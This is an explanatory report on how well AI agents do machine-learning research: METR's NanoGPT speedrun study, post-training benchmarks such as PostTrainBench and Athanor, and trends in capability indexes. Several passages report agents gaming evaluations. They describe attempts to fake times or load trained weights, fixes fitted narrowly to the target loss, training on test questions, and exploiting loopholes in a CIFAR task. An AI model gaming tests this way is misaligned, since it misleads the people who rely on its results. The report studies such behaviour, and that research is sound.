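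### What people spend on a 1% improvement

METR based the human line largely on interviews with two contributors, who had set 25 of the contest's first 82 records. METR asked them how long they had spent on six of those records, which it chose to cover different kinds of improvement.

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours of work (contributor's range) | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
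| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Most of this time went to ideas that failed. The person behind record 58, paired-head attention, spent about three days of a Christmas break working through about 30 ideas. Record 43 was a one-line change that worked after about two attempts. The time spent per 1% improvement varies fourteenfold across only six records. The hours are also recollections, which the two contributors gave as ranges that add up to 105 hours at the low end and 207 at the high end.

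METR's estimate also leaves out some of the work. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR doesn't count. That is 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Three of the six drew on published research, and METR doesn't count the time spent on that research either. The estimate also excludes people who tried and never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, but those 38 include only people who set a record.

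These omissions make human work look cheaper than it was. METR also leaves out the contributors' computing costs, but these matter less. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, or roughly $300 a record, while 24 hours of work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour costs $3,600.

To cover the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read each one's code changes, discussion and timing logs, and estimate how long a single experienced engineer would have needed. METR warned the model about hindsight, since a five-line change can follow weeks of failed attempts. The model estimated an average of 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% improvement. For the six records covered by the interviews, the hours contributors reported added up to 1.58 times the model's total, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by that factor. That gives about 16 hours,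 or $2,400, per 1% improvement, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The correction is imprecise because it is based on only six records. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the cost of 1% anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The correction also comes from the interviews, so the model's corrected estimate isn't an independent check on them. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. It estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor remembered 40. When METR had the model estimate each commit (saved code change) separately and added up the results, the totals correlated at 0.88 with its estimates for whole records. The model was therefore consistent, but it could have made the same errors in both sets of estimates.

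By this method, people spent about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, on the contest up to April 2026. Only about $50,000 of that came before around record 19, when they were mostly importing published techniques at around $200 per 1% improvement. METR uses the rate after that point for its human line and assumes it won't rise as the record falls further.

### Six models with up to $10,000 each

METR gave each model a run of up to five days and $10,000. The agents could use up to 32 H100 chips at a time, enough for four full-size experiments in parallel. They often stopped early, as Claude had in Prime Intellect's experiment, so METR's software prompted them to continue until they had used a large allowance of tokens.

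METR changed the task because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions. Agents could now edit only one file, and protected code ran the clock, so they could no longer report a false time. Before starting the clock, the protected code checked that the model was untrained, to prevent agents from loading the weights of a finished model. The agent's program also had to output the model's raw scores for each token, and protected code calculated the loss from these, so the program could no longer just print a loss of 3.28.

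METR told the agents to explore with a few runs and confirm promising programs with eight, to reduce the effect of lucky timings. Eight runs aren't enough when an agent tries hundreds of programs. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants. If single run times vary by 0.3%, the best of 650 variants with no real speedup would still look about 0.3% faster than the original, even with eight runs for each.

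METR therefore re-timed programs itself, running each at least 40 times. It included every program that had appeared to set a new best and the top three from each $500 of spending. The agent hadn't used these new runs to choose its programs, so luck in the original measurements couldn't affect the new times. With the same 0.3% variation, picking the best of the re-timed programs would add only about 0.1%.

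GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had no gains left after this check. The other four models, which included GPT-5.2, had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster than record 78, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. METR equates these speedups with one or two typical human records.

The difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be partly luck, because METR reports only one run of each. Its error bands cover noise in timing the programs but not variation between runs of the same model, which Prime Intellect found can be considerable.

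### What the maintainer would merge

The contest wouldn't accept every faster program. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the main changes made by the two best models. The gains in the table are estimates from the agents' own runs.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Plan for 1,390 steps instead of 1,450, with more of them in the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good |
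| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the range of some attention layers in the final stage | 0.6% | Merge, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the planned end until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Widen the attention range after the planned end | 0.1% | Merge, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Fix occasional out-of-memory crashes | about 0% | Reject, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights over recent steps for the final check | 0.5% | Merge, good |
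| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some large layers when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Prepare the training text faster | 0.4% | Merge, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some small groups of weights for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Merge, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Train longer at the lowest learning rate | 0.1% | Merge, less general |

The gains from the individual changes add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for GPT-5.5, but when METR timed the final programs again, it measured gains of 1.5% and 1%. Noise probably explains some of the difference, and some of the changes may save less time together than separately.

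METR regards the two brittle changes as a mild form of cheating. The first stops training at the first check where the loss reaches 3.28. The clock pauses during checks, so they add no time to the run. The second skips part of the work when the loss is close to the target. Neither breaks the protected code, but both depend on the exact target and would be little use for training another model. The maintainer thought techniques such as freezing layers late in training were reasonable in themselves, but objected to how closely the agent had fitted them to this contest.

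The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster way of preparing text the "coolest one" of the agents' changes. The model found it by checking its logs for how long each step took, much as a human contributor might. But the maintainer described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", acceptable in the contest but less useful elsewhere. Opus 4.8 tested dozens more settings after the last change that helped.

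Overall, the maintainer would merge about 70% of the ideas. METR gives no acceptance rate for human submissions, so we can't tell whether 70% is low. METR estimates that the acceptable ideas account for a smaller share of the speedup, about 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. People would produce those gains for $2,250 and $1,250, so the horizons are at most those amounts if we count only the acceptable changes.

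### How much depends on the human line

For the headline horizons, METR assumed that a 1% gain costs people $2,500. It also calculated the horizons for a much lower and a much higher cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's percentage gain at the crossing point.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
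|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues that its method is fairly robust because an error in the human cost should change the horizon more than it changes the agent's gain at the point where the agent's curve crosses the human line. The gain does change little if the true cost is higher than $2,500. Quadrupling the cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon more than fourfold but its gain only from 1.32% to 1.44%. The result is much less stable if the true cost is lower. At $1,000, people overtake Opus almost immediately, its horizon is 27 times shorter, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of it. METR warns in its follow-up that the horizon can be unstable when the curve and the line have similar slopes.

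The known omissions all lower the estimated cost of human work, so the true cost is probably above $2,500. The cost would also be higher for a company that pays its researchers more than $150 an hour. Its horizon might be $7,000 or more, but the agent would still have improved the program by only about 1.4%.

The table also shows roughly how the agents' gains changed with spending. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after spending $2,300 and almost nothing more after $9,400, so three-quarters of that money had little effect. The $14,400 figure for Opus 4.8 is above the stated budget of $10,000, so METR presumably extended a flat curve to get it.

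### The apple-picking model

Two METR researchers had described this pattern in March. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to a program to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them but picks slowly, whereas an agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones. If the agent can reach a share λ of the apples, and people and agents find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A per dollar, then after spending x_H on people and x_A on agents,

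share of apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose an agent can reach a fifth of the apples, and that the rates are 1 per $1,000 for the agent and 0.05 per $1,000 for people. With $1,000, the agent picks 13% of all the apples and people pick 5%. With $10,000, the agent picks the full 20% it can reach and people pick 39%. Both pick the same share at about $4,400, which is the expenditure horizon in this example.

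This is why running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. A second $4,400 would add only about a quarter of one percent of the apples, because the first run picked nearly all the apples the agent could reach. The best plan in the example is to spend about $1,560 on the agent and the rest on people. At that point, the agent has picked apples that would have cost $3,440 for people to pick. That saves about $1,900, which is less than half the horizon.

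The model also predicts that human work and agent work leave a program in different states. People pick high and low apples in proportion, so the agent's horizon stays at $4,400 however much work they have already done. An agent picks only low apples, so after one has spent $1,000 on the program, the horizon for the next agent of the same height falls to about $1,200. Two equally fast programs could therefore have very different horizons for an agent.

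The model implies that a contest's record drops once each time a more capable agent arrives, then resumes improving at its previous proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty don't expect these steps to be clearly visible in practice, because new AI models come out often and people use AI in their own work.

METR's July curves fit the model fairly well, since the agents gained quickly and then nearly stopped. People and agents showed a similar pattern on RE-Bench. But the agents' horizon was $3,300, or 22 hours of work at the wage METR used, which is shorter than Cunningham and Shetty had guessed. They put it at about a week of professional work on a well-optimised program in one place, and at about a month in another.

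The model also assumes that improvements are independent, so making one never brings another within reach. Prime Intellect's agents went below 3,000 steps only after people had published new methods, which suggests that human discoveries can put new improvements within agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect but leave it out for simplicity. If it is strong, it would be worth running the same agent again after each human record.

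### How minimal is the effect?

METR calls the effect minimal because a few thousand dollars is little next to the $250,000 of human work in the contest. But that work took two years, and an agent's run took at most five days. Between March and July, the record fell by only 2% a month. At that pace, Opus 4.8's 1.5% equaled about three weeks of progress, and the part the maintainer would accept equaled about two. During the previous winter, when the record was falling by 10% a month, 1.5% equaled about five days. So a run like this could bring the record forward once, by days or weeks, but further gains would require a better agent or new human ideas.

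METR acknowledges that the agents' software was inefficient. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the agents probably ran many more than they needed. Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% in total, which people would produce for $3,750, so its horizon couldn't have exceeded that amount even if its work had been free. Better software would make the same gain much cheaper, but it would change the conclusion only if it also led the agent to improvements that it missed, which METR thinks is unlikely.

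Earlier work by agents could be a bigger problem. Record 78 already included the improvements from all four records credited to agents, which together had cut training time by roughly 5%, more than three times the further reduction Opus 4.8 made. If Opus 4.8 would have found some of those improvements itself, its horizon would have been longer on a program that only people had tuned.

Newer models may have changed the results most. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and cites Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer computing steps for similar performance. A longer reach would move the horizon, but greater efficiency alone would barely move it, for the same reason that better software wouldn't.

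On the optimizer track, Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17% and Opus 4.8 by 8%, although Fable 5 ran for nearly three times as long. After one day, the reductions were 8.5% and 3.3%. If Fable 5 were also two to two and a half times as good as Opus 4.8 on the main contest, it would gain 3% to 4%, equivalent to about $7,500 to $10,000 of human work. This is a rough guess, because GPT-5.5 did far worse than Opus 4.8 on the optimizer track but came fairly close to it in METR's test.

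Results on a less mature contest suggest the same conclusion. The goal of that contest is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as quickly as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports tests of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which Fable 5 beat the best known result but also exploited loopholes in the task.

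In September, METR (2026) included a constrained version of the speedrun, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on the same test and on information from Anthropic. The judgement compares two Claude models, so it doesn't give a new figure for how agents compare with people. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

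The horizon may also stop working as a measure for newer models. If an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. For that case, METR's follow-up suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. If people need $10,000 to reach it and an agent needs $2,000, the agent costs a fifth as much.

The July study also tested agents only on their own, although most contributors who use AI work alongside it. In principle, a person who knows when to use an agent should do at least as well as either alone. METR cautions that this doesn't always happen, citing an earlier study in which people did worse with AI help. The separate curves for people and agents don't show how well the two would do together, so the study doesn't measure how much AI assistants sped up the people who set the other records.

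In November, METR piloted a way of testing such teams. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

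Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own tools. The result suggests that newer models can speed up optimisation work considerably even when a person is in charge. But both groups had an AI model, so the factor of 1.8 measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one. The total effect of AI help could be larger, or smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed people down. The task also differed from the NanoGPT speedrun, where two years of competition have left fewer easy improvements for a team to find in eight hours.

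## Agents that train models to score higher on public tests

Several newer benchmarks, unlike speedruns, fix the starting model and the time limit, then measure how well the trained model answers test questions. This further training is called post-training.

A base model has only learned to predict the next token, so it continues text well but often fails to follow instructions. Lambert (2026) explains in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training makes the model more useful. It relies on three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference tuning trains it on judgements about which answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can mark, and reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

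An agent can run this whole research loop, choosing the training data as well as the method. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to do this. Each agent had to raise the score of one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on one of seven public tests. The agents had internet access but no starter code or data. They were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring code or substitute another model.

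In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started training on 203,000 examples. That run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples, which brought the score to 28.7%. It used its last 48 minutes for a run on 30,000 examples, which reached 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62.

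### How much of the gap agents close

PostTrainBench uses the official version of each model, post-trained by its developer, as the human baseline. The table shows results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the general coding agents compared in *TrainExplorer* (2026). Each score is an average over the four models, and the last column gives the share of the gap between the base and official scores that the agent closed.

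| Test | Base | Agent | Official | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 21% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 | 36% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 | 53% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 | 74% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 78% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 87% |
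| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 | 111% |

The agent scored 36.2 overall, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official ones. The overall score weights each test by 1 ÷ (official score − base score), so the share of the overall gap an agent closes (here 66%) is the plain average of the last column. A very strong result on function calling can therefore make up for weak results in mathematics and writing.

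Some of these gains come from teaching the model to answer in the right format. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%, but the base models score 8.5% because they often don't give an answer that the scoring program can read. A model that guessed at random in the correct format would close 60% of the gap. When Rank and colleagues dropped the chat format and put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models' overall score rose to 18.1 without any training. The best agent in their March paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, about five points more. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by fixing formats, so the more recent scores above 30 are better evidence of skill.

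### Training for the test

In post-training, the agent usually chooses the training data, whereas in a speedrun the organisers do. The agent can therefore raise the score by using data that closely resembles the test. Even an honest agent tends to overfit to a visible test by keeping any change that improves the score, including changes that help only on those particular questions.

Some agents trained on the test questions. Rank and colleagues had another AI model audit the runs, and it flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84. One of the agent's scripts contained a comment describing its data as "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70 prompts with correct answers". In another case, the agent copied programming problems and changed the function names. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so the cheating that the auditor catches doesn't inflate the results. Subtler methods are harder to catch, such as when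 Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had got wrong and generated training examples aimed at those failures.

PostTrainBench can't show how far such gains carry over to other tests, because the test that guides the agent also supplies the final score. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents choose training data for mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once, and a fixed program does the fine-tuning. Over five rounds, an agent sees its model's answers and scores on one set of tests, but the final score comes from other tests that the agent never sees.

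The researchers took the model with the best visible score from each run and measured how much its score on the unseen tests had changed. Averaged over three base models and the five subjects, scores rose by 2.3 percentage points for Claude Code with Opus 5 and by 0.6 for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They fell by 0.3 for CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model.

The visible scores were somewhat informative. If Claude Code had always handed over the model from its last round, its average gain would have been only 1.0 points, and Codex's would have been 0.3. Wang and colleagues followed Codex round by round on one base model and found that visible and unseen scores moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. In programming, the visible score stayed within 3 points of its starting value while the unseen score rose by as much as 11.

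Claude Code improved the models less broadly than even the 2.3-point average suggests. Its largest gain was 14.8 points in medicine on the model Ministral-3-3B, which at first often failed to end its answers with an option letter. Without that result, the average falls to about 1.4 points. Mathematics scores fell in most cases. Except in programming, the unseen tests used different questions from the same source as the visible ones, so a model could do well on them without having become much more capable in general.

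The software around the model may explain part of the difference between agents. Wang and colleagues had one DeepSeek model train Qwen3-4B-Base in each of the three agents' software. The base model's score rose by 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. Opus 5 had raised it by about 1.7 points. The DeepSeek figures come from single runs, so luck may account for some of the variation.

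### Four agents and one general model

A larger experiment produced a model that matched an official release on tests the agents didn't know existed. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each for 104 hours. The agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. They could use public data but no other models, and received no research advice from people. The hidden tests covered the same six skills with different questions.

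| Model | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official instruct release | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Official hybrid release | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Official reasoning release | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model did about as well as the instruct release on both the visible and the hidden tests, and the small leads are within the margin of error. A badly overfitted model would have fallen behind on the hidden tests. The agents also guarded against lucky scores by retesting 23 of their best models. The first score had been too high in 19 cases, and the average excess across all 23 was 0.4 points. The reported scores are averages of repeated tests.

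Part of the gain came from the starter code that Zhou and colleagues supplied, which, run unchanged, closed about 40% of the gap to the instruct release on the visible tests and 30% on the hidden ones. The agents went further with known methods. Fine-tuning on public reasoning examples brought the visible score to 49.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.7. Averaging the weights of different agents' models, and pushing the result further from the base model, raised it to 65.5. The agents then trained the model on its own shortest correct answers and reached 66.1. The score rose to 67.3 when Zhou and colleagues later allowed longer answers and changed how the model chose each token.

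One agent found an important fix for repetitive answers. On five of the six visible tests, the scoring program always took the model's most probable next token, which often made the fine-tuned model repeat itself until it ran out of space. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because it trains on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. The agent used the scoring program's rule to generate a quarter of the practice answers, and also rebuilt its set of problems. Its model improved from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents soon copied the change. Although the fix was designed around the scoring rule, the model did at least as well when the researchers later scored it with random sampling.

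Training on data that resembled the test also helped. The multi-step tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and the agents trained their model on recorded solutions to games of this kind. The model scored 95.6 on the visible ALFWorld tasks, compared with 81.8 for the instruct release. It also did better on the hidden tasks, but those come from the same game. With ALFWorld excluded, the agents' model trails the instruct release by 1.8 points on the visible tests and 1.2 on the hidden ones.

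### What a small model could reach

Unlike a speedrun, these tests have a known maximum score of 100. But a 4-billion-parameter model has a limited capacity for knowledge and reasoning, so its practical ceiling is lower, and nobody knows exactly where it is. The official models' scores are a lower bound on that ceiling. Agents have already passed the official average on function calling, so the ceiling can be higher than an official score.

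Qwen's reasoning release scored 80.5 on Athanor's visible tests, so a model of this size and family can score at least that high. It is arguably a fairer comparison than the instruct release because, like the agents' model, it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the hidden tests, the agents closed 72% of the gap between the base model's score and the reasoning release's score.

But the agents' progress slowed well before that level. They reached a visible score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. Some of the slowdown probably came from a lack of new ideas. Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source of data. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and later attempts to build on different data did worse. However, the agents may have less room to improve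 than the table suggests, because Alibaba trained its small models with help from its own larger ones, which the agents couldn't use.

### No comparison at equal cost

None of these experiments shows agents beating the best human recipe for the same money. The closest case is function calling in PostTrainBench, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent's ten hours of chip time in PostTrainBench cost at most about $30, whereas official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. In other runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had often trained on the test's own questions, because the public copy labels them as training data, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 94% suggests that the advantage is real.

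But the agent only had to improve one score, while Google needed a model that could also hold a conversation, write, solve problems and behave safely. An engineer with ten hours, one chip and the same narrow goal might also have beaten the official model. Rank and colleagues warn against taking the result as a sign that agents can replace the whole process.

Athanor avoids this problem by requiring one general model. Its total cost was about $11,800, of which the agents' own inference made up 9%. That figure excludes what somebody else paid to train and run the stronger model that produced the main data. The cost of the official release is also hard to isolate, because the release depends partly on Alibaba's larger models. The instruct release dates from July 2025, so the agents could use methods published later. A fair test would give human researchers the same 32 chips, four days and public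 data.

### Better agents, but not necessarily faster progress

Successive generations of agents have scored higher on PostTrainBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, closed 5% of the overall gap to the official models. Opus 4.5 closed 22%, Opus 4.6 36%, Opus 4.7 48% and Opus 4.8 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, closed 66%. The newer figures come from *TrainExplorer* and the older ones from Rank and colleagues. Two agents appear in both sets, and their scores differ by little more than a point from one set to the other, so the comparison is sound enough for a rise this large.

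Better software can also raise the score without a better model. *TrainExplorer* describes a system that gives agents a library of more than 300 research papers and has them change one part of the training process at a time, so they can tell what caused a gain. With GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0, compared with 31.7 for Claude Code running the same model. It closed 72% of the gap, partly by giving its agents more human research to draw on.

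These results show that agents quickly got better at post-training, but not that the best small models improved faster than they would have without agents, because the official models in the comparison stay the same. Most of the agents' progress was toward scores that human teams had already reached. ParetoRSI-Gym and Athanor each tested agents at one point in time, so neither provides a trend. Athanor's agents matched the instruct release in just over four days, but that release was already more than a year old, and the official reasoning model was still 15 points ahead on the hidden tests.

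## Faster progress on general capability tests, and how much of it automation explains

If automated research helps companies build better models, the best models' scores on general tests should be rising faster than they would otherwise. Scores have risen faster since 2024, and Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before. The earlier speedup came too soon for agents to have caused it. AI may well have caused much of the later one, but Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence private.

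### The break in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, looked for a speedup in four measures of progress. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

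Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This penalises flexible curves that match the past closely but predict badly.

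Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. These models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact size of the speedup is uncertain.

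WeirdML scores rose along a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. The other measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

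In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the index had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The new trend line also began nearly 5 points above the old one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before those models came out, and found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The April date may result from fitting a bent line to data that contain a jump, since the line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level after it.

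### Too early for automated research

Agents could do little research on their own in 2024. Even the early-2025 models that Zhao and colleagues tested recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on NanoGPT tasks without hints, and the first NanoGPT record credited to an agent came a year after the first reasoning models. Work on those reasoning models must have started well before their release. Programmers already had AI assistants, but these seem unlikely to have doubled the pace of the whole field within a few months.

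Epoch points instead to reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power when models answer. These changes arrived over the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

Agents could have added a second speedup later, but the index shows no sign of one up to the summer of 2026. The best model's Epoch score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, even though agents became far better at research between the two periods.

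The steady rate doesn't prove that agents had no effect. New ideas may have become harder to find, in which case progress might have slowed without AI help. A change in pace also takes a long time to show up in the index. If the pace had doubled in June 2026, the best score would be about 178 by the end of December. That is just above Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model at that date, which is 166 to 176 assuming no change in pace.

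### Why percentages mislead near the top

Saturation can create or hide an acceleration when a trend uses percentage scores. A model that improves from 50% to 67% on a test gains 17 points, and one that improves from 96% to 98% gains only two. Yet both roughly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, from 1 to 2 in one case and from 24 to 49 in the other. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, treats the two gains as equal:

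log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers

The log-odds rise by about 0.71 in both cases. A model whose log-odds rise by 1 each year might score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. Its yearly gains would be 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so steady improvement would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

Even in log-odds, scores near the top of a test contain little information. The difference between 96% and 98% on a 500-question test is ten answers, and the statistical uncertainty in the log-odds is about three times as large at 97% as at 50%. Errors in the answer key also matter more near the top, because the log-odds formula treats 100% as attainable.

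FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly a benchmark can become saturated. GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, scored 19% on it in one of Epoch's tests. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

The difference between 19% and 94% is 4.2 units of log-odds. Part of that difference reflects the gap between a small model and the best ones, so it overstates how much the best score rose. But another gain of the same size would take the score to 99.9%, or less than one mistake on a test of a few hundred problems. FrontierMath therefore can't measure another advance of that size, whether people or agents produce it.

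### Joining easy and hard tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a longer trend has to combine several. The mathematics index in Epoch's April analysis uses a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds on any given question.

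Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and *a* is 1 for both. The table shows the expected scores of three models.

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The easy test provides most of the information about the weakest model but almost none about the difference between the best two, which the hard test measures better. Scores from models that have taken both tests show how much the tests differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, which suggests a difference of about 2.7 units if a is 1.

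Linking tests this way can go wrong if a developer trains its models for one test and not the other. The gap in difficulty between the tests will then seem larger or smaller than it is, which shifts the scores of models evaluated on only one of them. An index also depends on which tests its makers choose. If most of the tests cover mathematics and programming, progress in those subjects will look like general progress.

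The size of a point on Epoch's index is partly a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the formula determines the spacing of the other models. Ten points at the top of the scale may represent a different amount of research than ten points lower down, so an index that rises twice as fast doesn't show that researchers are producing twice as much.

Even an index becomes less precise when the newest models saturate most of its tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress, compared with 3.2 points for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. In November 2026, Epoch changed its statistical method to estimate this uncertainty better.

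Anthropic had the same problem with its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's system card, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the apparent acceleration also depended on where Anthropic divided the trend. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

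### Regaining room by demanding consistency

Developers of a saturated test can write harder questions or make the scoring stricter. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), uses stricter scoring. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

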